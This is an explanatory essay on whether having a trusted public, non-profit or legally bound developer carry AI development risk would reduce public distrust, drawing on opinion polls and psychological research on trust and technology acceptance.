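# Public distrust of AI and who should carry the risk of developing it

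## The proposal and the argument behind it

Many people distrust artificial intelligence (AI), and many distrust the companies that build it. One proposed remedy is for an institution that people regard as responsible to carry the development risk, meaning the chance that building or releasing AI causes harm or loss. The institution might be a government, a company under strict legal duties, or a non-profit organisation. The argument is that this arrangement would reduce distrust and allow beneficial projects that public opposition might otherwise block.

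Versions of the idea differ in how much they would change. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argued that a small public shareholding could ease the "legitimacy crisis" of the largest AI firms. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with little or no vote, and the firms would still run themselves. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) went further, proposing that governments, national laboratories, universities and non-profits provide and maintain AI models as public infrastructure, like roads or water. An essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposed that the UK government set up a "British AI Corporation", loosely modelled on the BBC. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, went furthest, calling for public ownership of the companies themselves and arguing that a technology this dangerous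 cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs.

The proposal is based on what people will accept, and from whom, while arguments for state control of AI are usually based on what AI would do to people. Adam Thierer, who opposes state control, listed those arguments in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as safety, security, the protection of jobs and the sharing of wealth. If the proposal's argument is right, a public laboratory could face less opposition than a private one even if it were no safer.

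### The six premises

Written out as an argument, the proposal has six premises.

1. Much of the distrust concerns who develops AI, and not only what the technology does.
2. When people trust an institution, some of that trust carries over to its technology.
3. Public support affects which projects governments and communities allow.
4. An institution can take on the risk of development in a way that the public can see.
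5. One accountable developer does this better than several competing ones.
6. Some real form of organisation can fill the role.

If people object to the developer, and judge a technology partly by who makes it, then a better-regarded developer should face less distrust. If public support also affects which projects governments allow, less distrust should let more projects go ahead. The last three premises describe the institution that would bring this about. The conclusion covers only beneficial projects, but none of the six premises distinguishes beneficial projects from harmful ones, and a developer everybody trusted would find both easier to pursue.

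### Developers and frontier AI

A developer is the organisation that trains an AI model (sets its behaviour using large amounts of data) and decides on its release. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, similarly defines a frontier developer as whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates developers from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in a product or service. Many people meet AI through a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, and may not know who trained the model. This complicates any claim about whose reputation affects how people see AI.

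Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as more capable ones appear. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, whereas SB 53 covers models that took a large amount of computing power to train. Under the capability definition, an institution that took over frontier development would have to keep pace with the most capable models year after year, or its own models would soon no longer count as frontier AI.

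### Trust, legitimacy and accountability

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot check, because one believes in their intentions and competence. A parent who leaves a child with a babysitter trusts the babysitter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* names three conditions: the parent accepts the possibility of betrayal, relies on the babysitter's competence, and relies on the babysitter's willingness to do the job. Trust is usually limited to particular things, so the parent may trust the babysitter with the child but not with the car. Someone may likewise trust a government to pay pensions on time but not to train an AI model.

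Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is the property of deserving to be relied on, whether or not people do so. Either can exist without the other. The philosopher O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, gave the example of the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their money, though he didn't deserve it. An honest mechanic with a shabby workshop may deserve trust but have no customers. O'Neill concluded that more trust is a poor aim in itself, and that people should try to trust only the trustworthy.

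The proposal depends on people regarding an institution as responsible, and people can trust an institution that isn't trustworthy. If a popular but careless ministry took over AI development from an unpopular but careful company, distrust might well fall even though people would be worse off.

Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness requires beyond competence, and their answers affect whether a company could be trustworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough, because a trustworthy person wants the relationship to last and so takes the other's interests into account. On this view, a company that behaves well to keep its customers would count as trustworthy. Annette Baier required goodwill, and by that standard the same company is merely reliable, like an alarm clock. Both views have known difficulties. People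 trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, which counts against Baier's view. The problem for Hardin's is that someone who wants to keep a relationship going can still neglect interests that the other party doesn't know are at stake. An AI developer, for example, could please its customers while ignoring a danger they had never heard of.

Legitimacy is the general belief that an institution has the right to do what it does, even among people who dislike a particular decision. A footballer who thinks the referee got a penalty wrong still plays on, because awarding penalties is the referee's job. Abiri (2026) argued in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance does not guarantee legitimacy, since an AI system can be accurate and safe while the people who live with it dispute its makers' right to set the rules. Abiri's example was Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that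 reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Such a board can make the decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot show why a company should hold that power, since no political community granted it. A state developer would start with an advantage here, at least where people accept the state.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For example, the treasurer of a sports club is accountable if the members can inspect the books at the annual meeting and vote the treasurer out.

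Members who have the books audited need not trust the treasurer very much. Past a certain point, people who monitor and constrain others trust them less. O'Neill remarked in a lecture text from the University of Cambridge that people with guarantees or proofs don't need trust, but also held that all guarantees are incomplete and ultimately depend on trust. The members still have to trust whoever audits the books. Accountability may therefore move trust from the developer to its overseers.

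### Who develops frontier AI now

Companies develop nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 such models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 and universities produced one without company involvement. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. The research group Epoch AI compiled the underlying list by hand and included some models for their historical significance or citations rather than their capability, so the count is only a rough guide to the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of the training data, or the length of training, for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders cannot check these details themselves, so they can only decide whether to trust the companies.

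State, commercial and non-profit developers differ in who owns them, who appoints their leaders and who receives any surplus (the money left after costs). A government owns a state developer, ministers or a public body appoint its head, and any surplus goes into public funds. Shareholders own a commercial developer, elect the board that appoints its chief executive, and have the claim on its profits. A non-profit has no shareholders. Its board typically chooses its own new members and the chief executive, and must spend any surplus on the non-profit's stated purpose. The Allen Institute for AI, which had a model in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, is one such non-profit.

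Real organisations can mix these features. Kalash cited reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, presented as a way for citizens to share in the gains from AI. If the stake carried no vote, the public would have a claim on part of the surplus but no power to appoint anyone. A company under strict legal duties is still a commercial developer, because the law limits what its leaders may do without changing who owns it.

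### What the proposal cannot do without

Suppose two patients object to an AI system that reads scans at their hospital. One thinks the company behind it will sell her medical records, and the other wants a human doctor to look at his scan. A more trusted developer might reassure the first patient, but the second doesn't object to the developer. Premise 1, that much of the distrust concerns who develops AI, is therefore a matter of degree. The proposal depends on there being some people like the first patient, and the more of them there are, the more distrust a change of developer could remove.

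The argument needs premise 2. If trust in an institution did not carry over to its technology, people could think well of the institution and still refuse what it built. Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's school of government, defended the premise in The Manila Times in 2026, arguing that most people cannot assess technical evidence themselves, so their trust in a technology depends partly on their confidence in the institutions that develop, market and regulate it. *Conditional Values* (2026) identifies the same assumption in much of the research on AI governance, under the name "trust-transfer model", and warns against treating trust in companies, regulators and scientific experts as interchangeable. The proposal requires trust in the *developer* to carry over to AI, so evidence that people accept a technology when they trust its regulator would support a different claim.

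The second half of the proposal, that beneficial projects could go ahead, depends on premise 3, which links public support to permission. Public support has to affect permission largely through politics. A job applicant whose CV is sorted by an AI system is not the system's customer and cannot switch to another one, so this kind of distrust affects projects, if at all, through votes, laws and local permits. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, argued that even well-designed oversight may meet resistance if the public distrusts the body in charge. If governments approved projects regardless of public opinion, a trusted developer might still make people feel better about AI, but it would not lead to more projects being approved.

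The three premises about distrust, trust and permission fit equally well with a rival proposal, which is to leave development to companies and give the public a regulator it trusts. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) defended that position against two economists who had argued for nationalising parts of the industry, and held that the state would do better as referee than as main player. Woods similarly concluded that technology companies should help governments build effective regulation. Supporters of a responsible developer therefore have to show that carrying the risk achieves something that regulation does not.

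Premise 4 provides this, and without it the proposal would only put a respected name on the product. Taking on risk can mean paying for failure, accepting legal liability for harm, bearing the duty to prevent harm, or answering for it politically. Sanders (2026) argued in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that people will withhold their trust from AI until they have some assurance of its safety and know that its developers and deployers must answer for what they do, which suggests that such burdens matter. The public must also know about the burden to be reassured by it. Even then, Kalash warned, a state with shares in an AI company may grow less willing to investigate it, and public stakes could become a way to pass losses to taxpayers after private investors have taken the gains.

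The argument also needs Premise 6, because some institution has to do the job. Sargent and colleagues sorted proposals for governing AI by who would be in charge: a national government, a foreign government, a multinational body, a public-private partnership, private industry, or nobody in particular. Their scheme also covers who could run the most capable models under each arrangement. Under a national government, that might still include contracted companies and some universities. Having many options does not show that any of them would work. A suitable institution must have the public's trust, deserve it, carry the risk visibly and keep up with the frontier, and one that meets some of these requirements may not meet the others.

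Premise 5, that one accountable developer does better than several competing ones, is the only premise that can be dropped without undermining the rest. Several developers, each carrying its own risk in public view, would satisfy the other five. Having a single developer might strengthen the case by making it obvious who answers for a failure, but it brings its own dangers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research group Forethought, considers merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It finds the overall balance very unclear but tentatively judges that a merger would be harmful because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* nonetheless favours a first AGI project led jointly by several governments over a private one. The two positions are compatible,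 since the first is about how many developers there should be and the second is about who should lead them.

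## What the public distrusts, and whom

Most Americans distrust the companies that develop AI. Most also expect AI to cost jobs, and few would let it make important decisions alone. Those two worries would apply equally to models from public laboratories and from companies. Premise 1, that much of the distrust concerns who develops AI, is therefore at best partly right. Opinion polls give some idea of how much of the distrust concerns developers.

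### Distrust of the companies

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from 30 September, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent had none, and 3 percent had a lot. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

Some of this may be ordinary distrust of big business. Verasight asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June whether various kinds of company did more good than harm (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Thirty-seven percent thought AI companies did more harm, and 27 percent more good. Respondents rated banks and drug companies better, oil companies slightly worse, social media companies much worse (51 percent to 16), and tobacco companies worst of all. AI companies are thus unpopular in roughly the way other large industries are. That is mildly encouraging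 for the proposal, because a developer that wasn't a large company might escape some of the hostility.

People doubt the companies' intentions in particular. When Verasight asked why AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry, 43 percent of people said it was mainly to benefit themselves, 9 percent said it was mainly to protect the public, and a third had no view. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, from March 2026, only 5 percent thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, and 47 percent thought they were not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. If trust requires belief in someone's intentions as well as their competence, people could trust a public body or a non-profit more than a company, even if its engineers were no better.

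The distrust also extends to organisations that use AI but don't develop it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. A new developer would do little to reduce this distrust, because the same banks and employers would still use the models.

### Fears about the technology

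Job loss is one of the most widespread fears. In Verasight's poll, 87 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about it, and 90 percent were concerned about large cyberattacks using AI. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. A model that can do a bookkeeper's job can do it whether a company or a government trained it, though a government might release the model more slowly or compensate people who lost their jobs.

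Many people also want a human involved. In the March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than people. Eighty-one percent wanted both AI and a human, 14 percent wanted only a human, and 3 percent wanted only AI. A more trusted developer would not satisfy people who want a doctor to look at their scans.

People object more strongly when AI would decide something about a person's life. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults from July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent would not let AI play any part. Yet 72 percent of the same sample had used at least one major AI tool. Pew Research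 Center (2025) found Americans more open to AI in forecasting the weather and developing medicines than in matchmaking or religion. Because these attitudes depend on the task, a trusted developer may face little resistance to some beneficial projects.

Misuse is harder to classify because the people who might misuse a model are usually not its developer, but a careful developer can make misuse more difficult. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about AI agents that act on their own.

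Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The news site El Balad reported a September poll by Quinnipiac that asked what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, 14 percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent wanted a faster one.

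The objection that AI is moving too fast is partly a complaint about developers, because competition between companies helps to set the pace. A developer without rivals or shareholders could go more slowly. But the proposal is meant to let more projects go ahead, and someone who wants AI to slow down might dislike that even if they trusted the new developer.

### Government rated alone and against companies

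Government is the most obvious alternative to a company, and Americans rate it poorly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67 percent of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". The two figures add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent of adults must have lacked confidence in both.

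Four months later, more respondents chose the government than AI companies in both of Verasight's questions about them. The first was about a new model from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that Anthropic and the government were in dispute over the model's safety at the time. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether it was safe, "if you had to pick", 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The second question was about who should generally have the final say in such disputes. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15 percent chose AI companies, and 35 percent were unsure.

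Part of the explanation is that rating and choosing are different tasks. A person who rates the government three out of ten and the companies two has little confidence in either, but would pick the government if forced to choose. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies scored slightly higher than the government in Pew's ratings.

The pollsters also asked about different tasks. Pew Research Center asked whether the government could regulate effectively, which is largely a question of competence. Verasight first asked who should judge a company's product, and people can doubt a company's verdict on its own model without thinking highly of the government. Verasight's question about who should have the final say was closer to a question of legitimacy, since someone may expect the government to regulate badly and still think it should decide.

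The answers by party support this reading. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Confidence evidently depends a good deal on who is in office. But the parties barely differed on who should have the final say. Verasight found that 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans favoured the government.

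This advantage is of limited use to a state developer, because people were choosing a judge for disputes with companies, and a government that trained its own models would be a party to such disputes. Other results also show support for outside control of the companies. Quinnipiac University found 86 percent in favour of making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, with 9 percent opposed. In Verasight's poll, 89 percent wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment, and 81 percent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. These results are consistent with the rival proposal of private developers under a trusted regulator, but they don't show that people prefer it to a public developer, since neither pollster offered a public developer as an option.

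### The RAND study

Sargent and colleagues came closer to the proposal by asking who should run the systems. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a standing panel at RAND, an American research organisation, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. They first asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit. On a scale up to 10, 48 percent answered 10 and 78 percent answered 6 or more.

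The researchers then asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents chose one answer from a list in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among respondents who did choose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues present these as views about oversight, but managing and operating a system is closer to a developer's work than to a regulator's. If the answers are read as views about who should develop AI, most respondents who chose an arrangement preferred shared control to a purely private or purely national developer. The list contained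 no university or non-profit, so the study doesn't show how much support either would have had.

The researchers used a multinomial logit regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the odds of choosing one answer over a baseline, here "none of the above", with the other characteristics held constant. According to their coefficients, each extra point of importance a respondent gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent and the US government by about 12 percent. It lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9 percent and made no clear difference to the odds of choosing public-private partnerships.

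Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent and American private firms by about 11 percent. Men's odds of choosing private firms or a public-private partnership were roughly two and a half times women's. People with household incomes above $50,000 had more than twice the odds of the poorest group of choosing either kind of partnership. Every older generation was more favourable to private firms than Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey.

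If the people who chose "none of the above" had no opinion, a well-designed institution might win them over. If they were rejecting every institution on the list, the proposal faces a more serious problem. Sargent and colleagues take the first view, with some evidence. The list had no "don't know" option, so undecided people may have chosen "none of the above" instead, and the large number of people who told Verasight that they were unsure or unfamiliar with the matter suggests that many are undecided. The regression also supports this view. The less importance people gave to American leadership in AI, the more likely they were to choose "none of the above" rather than any other answer, as one would expect of people with little interest in the subject.

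The answer "none of the above" probably mixed undecided people with people who objected to the whole list. Taken literally, it is a rejection, and Pew's figures show that at least a quarter of Americans lack confidence in both government and companies. If the answer only meant having no opinion, people who cared more about monitoring should have moved from it towards institutions of every kind. Instead, they moved towards multinational partnerships and the US government, and away from private firms. A second survey could separate the two groups by offering "don't know" and "I would trust none of these" as different answers.

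### Universities, the military and other bodies

People may distrust "the government" and still trust a particular part of it. In an early survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, asked about specific institutions. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that they interviewed 2,387 Americans and matched them to a sample of 2,000. Fifty percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to build AI, and 49 percent in the US military. Confidence in the federal and state governments was lower than in either, though the military is part of the federal government. The centre's own report, GovAI (2019), found that people trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage the technology.

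These results come from before ChatGPT, when few people had used a chatbot or heard of the companies that now lead the field, so the ranking may have changed. If it still roughly holds, it gives the proposal mixed support. Some public bodies have a better reputation than government in general, which might help an academic or military developer. But even the most trusted developer on the list had the confidence of only half the public. Universities, the best-regarded candidate, are also among the least able to do the job, because they build very few leading models without company help.

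### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually distrustful of their government on AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults, reported by Stanford HAI, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of the 30 countries surveyed and well below the average of 54 percent. The share was 32 percent in Japan, 39 percent in Great Britain, 76 percent in Indonesia and 81 percent in Singapore. A state developer would start from a much better position in Singapore than in the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based.

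Wording accounts for some of the differences between polls. In another 2025 survey that Stanford HAI cites, Pew asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, and 44 percent of Americans did. The two 2025 polls of Americans differ by 13 points, so small differences between polls deserve little weight. That gap is still far too small to explain the 50-point difference between the United States and Singapore. In the same Pew survey, 43 percent of Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, almost as many as trusted their own government, which makes the support for multinational partnerships in the RAND study less surprising.

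Trust in the technology also varies widely between countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Just over half of employees trusted AI for work. The share was much higher in India, China and Nigeria than in most of Europe and North America. The survey was online, so in some poorer countries the sample was more urban and educated than the population.

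Worry about AI eliminating jobs seems to have causes besides distrust of government, at least in Japan and the United States. The Japanese trust their government on AI almost as little as Americans trust theirs, yet Stanford HAI reports that more than 60 percent of Japanese respondents expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States, 67 percent expected it to eliminate jobs.

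### How much of the distrust concerns the developer

None of these pollsters asked people whether they would drop their objections if someone else built AI. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, however, 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies, while 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At least 21 percent of adults therefore distrusted the leaders without expecting AI to do them more harm than good. They most resemble the patient who objects to the company behind the scanner, and the proposal could plausibly address their objections. Some may still object to the technology for other reasons, such as its effect on other people's jobs.

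For many others, a new developer would address only one of two worries. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce jobs and about 73 percent did not say they trusted businesses to use it responsibly, so at least half must have given both answers. These people might think better of AI if a body they trusted developed it, but they would still have as much reason to fear for their jobs.

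The two kinds of distrust are also less separate than the questions suggest. Rutgers University found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 percent. Members of both parties were judging the same technology, so the most likely explanation is political, with many people judging AI partly by whom they associate with it. That supports premise 1, and the shifts of 11 and 12 points show roughly how far such associations can move opinion.

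## Whether trust in an institution makes people accept its technology

Premise 2 is that trust in an institution partly carries over to its technology. If many people judge AI partly by whom they associate with it, they might then be more willing to accept it from an institution they trust. Psychologists have studied the link between trust and acceptance for decades, mostly with nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food. They have usually found that people who trust the institutions behind a technology also tend to accept it. The proposal depends on trust causing acceptance, but psychologists disagree about whether it does.

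### Siegrist's model

*The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) proposes a causal model in which trust affects acceptance of gene technology only through perceived benefit and perceived risk. In this model, people who trust the institutions using the technology expect more benefit from it and see less risk in it. Perceived benefit makes people more willing to accept the technology, and perceived risk makes them less willing. A shopper who trusts a seed company, for example, might assume that its modified maize is useful and safe, and buy it for those reasons.

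Siegrist tested the model on survey answers from 1,001 Swiss citizens aged 18 to 74, using structural equation modelling. In this method, a researcher draws arrows between variables to show which are supposed to affect which. A computer then estimates the strength of each arrow, called a path coefficient, and checks how closely the whole diagram reproduces the correlations in the data. To find the total effect of trust on acceptance, one multiplies the coefficients along each route and adds the results:

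total effect = (trust → benefit) × (benefit → acceptance) + (trust → risk) × (risk → acceptance)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit of trust raises perceived benefit by 0.5, and each unit of perceived benefit raises acceptance by 0.6. Trust then raises acceptance by 0.3 through perceived benefit. If each unit of trust also lowers perceived risk by 0.4, and each unit of perceived risk lowers acceptance by 0.3, that adds 0.12, for a total of 0.42. The effect shrinks at each step, so it can be modest even when every link is fairly strong. In *Trust in Scientists and Food Manufacturers*, the agricultural economist James (2005) described the effect Siegrist found as positive but small.

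The model fitted the data very well for both men and women. Women trusted the institutions more than men did, but they saw less benefit in gene technology and accepted it less. Other influences on perceived benefit outweighed any effect of trust. People could similarly trust a public AI laboratory and still see little use for what it made.

Trust in companies and trust in public bodies may also work differently. The review *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* describes a Chinese survey of 1,091 people about GM food. Respondents who trusted companies saw less risk in the food, while those who trusted public bodies saw more benefit. If that pattern held for AI, trust in a public developer would do more to convince people that AI was worthwhile than that it was safe. One survey about food is weak evidence, but it is a reason to treat the two routes in Siegrist's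 model separately.

### How easily people lose trust

In a 1993 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic gave people imaginary news about a nuclear power plant and asked how much each event would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad events had a much greater effect than good ones on the trust people reported, according to *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004). Slovic's asymmetry principle is that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

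The method has a weakness, since people were predicting their own reactions to hypothetical events. Prior beliefs might also explain part of the result. Someone who already dislikes nuclear power has a reason to believe bad news about a plant and discount good news, so they would show the asymmetry even if trust were not fragile in general.

If Slovic was right that trust is easier to lose than to gain, replacing a distrusted developer might work faster than reforming it, because years of good conduct would do little to repair a damaged reputation. But frontier developers release new models often, and a single serious failure could lose the replacement more trust than many uneventful releases had built.

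### Shared values and past performance

A new institution also has no record to judge. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model*, distinguished two reasons for cooperating with someone. They used "trust" more narrowly than usual, to mean reliance based on a judgement that the other party has similar values, and "confidence" to mean reliance based on past performance. A patient might trust a new family doctor who shares her dislike of unnecessary treatment, and have confidence in a surgeon with an excellent record whose values she doesn't know. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, used the distinction to explain how trust relates to perceived risk.

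In these terms, people could trust a new AI developer from its first day, because they could infer something about its values from its stated purpose, owners and leaders. They could not yet have confidence in it, because it would not have done anything. A government could partly avoid this problem by giving the work to an established public laboratory or by taking over a company with its staff. People would still have to judge whether the laboratory's past success was relevant to the new work, or whether the company's staff would perform as well under different owners.

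Relying on shared values for public support is risky in a divided country. If support for a state developer depended on its leaders' values, it would probably swing after elections, as Americans' confidence in the government's regulation of AI has. A good safety record would be a steadier basis for support, but would take years to build.

An influential 2000 study by Siegrist and George Cvetkovich supported Ngaire Woods's point that people rely on institutions when they can't assess the evidence themselves. They asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that trust in the authorities' competence correlated with perceived risk and benefit only for hazards the students felt they knew little about. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024), and got results that contradicted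 the original.

In unplanned analyses, Pauer and colleagues found signs that trust matters more when people feel they have too little personal control over a hazard. This would fit the proposal, since almost nobody can control whether a laboratory trains a more powerful model. However, the trust question was about the authorities *regulating* each hazard, so a trusted regulator might reassure people who feel powerless just as well as a trusted developer could.

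### Whether acceptance comes first

The main challenge to Siegrist's model is that the causation may run the other way. People may trust or distrust the companies that make GM food because they already like or dislike the idea of it. The psychologist Richard Eiser and colleagues defended this view, which researchers call associationist and which treats trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit as expressions of one general attitude to the technology. A good statistical fit cannot rule this out, because a model with some of its causal directions reversed may fit the same correlations equally well.

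Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food. They concluded that trust in regulation expressed how acceptable people found the food rather than determining it, which is the associationist view. Affect, a general good or bad feeling about the subject, accounted for much of the variation shared by trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability. A team that included Nocella also found support for the associationist view in consumer surveys in Italy and Germany.

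That team also argued, on conceptual grounds, that people need trust only where they already see some risk, so trust cannot be what makes them see it. This argument is weaker than the survey results. A parent may know that leaving a child with a babysitter carries some risk, and still judge the risk to be smaller because she trusts the babysitter.

If the associationist view is right, replacing the developer would not change people's general feeling about AI, and they might come to feel the same way about the new developer. A university that took over frontier AI could lose some of its good reputation without improving AI's.

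James tried to correct for reverse causation statistically, using telephone interviews with 1,067 Americans from 1997 and 1998. More than 90 percent had at least some trust in what university scientists said about biotechnology, and 55 percent had at least some trust in what food manufacturers said. To remove the part of trust that resulted from support, James used people's other answers to predict how likely each person was to trust each group, then used these predictions instead of the trust people reported to explain their support for biotechnology in farming and food. Trust still had a large effect. Raising trust in scientists by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ, increased support by 41 percent, and the same rise in trust in manufacturers increased it by nearly 23 percent.

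This result is less encouraging for a university developer than it appears, because James's correction probably left in much of the general attitude it was supposed to remove. The correction works only if the answers used to predict trust affect support through trust alone, and the ones James used almost certainly did not. They included beliefs about whether biotechnology would reduce world hunger or cause new diseases. A person who expects it to reduce hunger has a reason to support it even without trusting anyone.

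The figure for scientists is especially doubtful. Only two answers clearly predicted trust in them. One was the belief that biotechnology will improve life, which James also used to predict support directly. The other was the belief that current regulations were sufficient, which changed the likelihood of trusting scientists by only about 5 percent. When James included both kinds of trust in one analysis, the effect of trust in scientists was no longer statistically significant, probably because the two kinds overlapped so much.

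An experiment can better test whether trust affects acceptance, because the researchers decide what each person sees. In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, then gave them information about GM beer or yoghurt, attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. The source made very little difference to people's attitudes afterwards. People's attitudes to GM food seemed to determine how far they trusted the source.

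This is the strongest evidence for reverse causation, but it concerns trust in whoever provides information about a product. Frewer and colleagues did not tell participants that a different organisation had made the beer. A consumer might ignore a government leaflet about a company's product and still feel differently about the product if a government laboratory had made it.

The order of events also provides some evidence for Siegrist's view. Pauer and colleagues cite a study in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted people's later responses to the risk. The accident did not produce that trust, because the trust came first, but a long-standing feeling about nuclear power could still have produced both the trust and the later responses. Siegrist's review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), concluded that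 the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people, that most surveys provide limited information about causality, and that researchers should run more experiments.

### Experiments that change the developer

The most direct test of premise 2 would describe the same product to everyone and randomly vary who they were told had made it. Research on GM food comes fairly close. In *Do consumers care how a genetically engineered food was created or who created it?*, Lusk, McFadden and Wilson (2018) found that Americans' support for a GM food depended on who they thought had created the technology. This fits the premise, but people who already dislike GM food may be quicker to assume that a large corporation created it, an explanation that random assignment would rule out.

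The same paper found that worries about safety were related to beliefs about who benefits from the technology. *Beyond GMOs*, a 2026 review of gene-edited crops, reports that people are less willing to accept traits that benefit only producers or large companies. Who owns a developer could therefore matter even to people who don't trust it. Citizens who expected a share of the gains from a public AI laboratory might see more benefit in its work, even if they still doubted its competence.

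Vaccine researchers have used random assignment more directly, in conjoint experiments. Participants choose between imaginary products whose features the researchers combine at random, and their choices show how much each feature matters. *Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination* varied a vaccine's manufacturer along with its efficacy, side effects, type of approval and cost. *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* varied the country of origin and the agency or politician endorsing the vaccine, among other features.

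Researchers have repeatedly found that people prefer vaccines from their own country. When studies randomly assign the country of origin that people see, general attitudes to vaccination cannot explain this preference, because those attitudes are the same on average whichever country is shown. So who makes a vaccine can affect whether people accept it. But this may not be because they trust an institution. They may treat the country as a clue to the vaccine's quality, or they may dislike the other country. Choosing between countries is also different from choosing between a government, a company and a non-profit.

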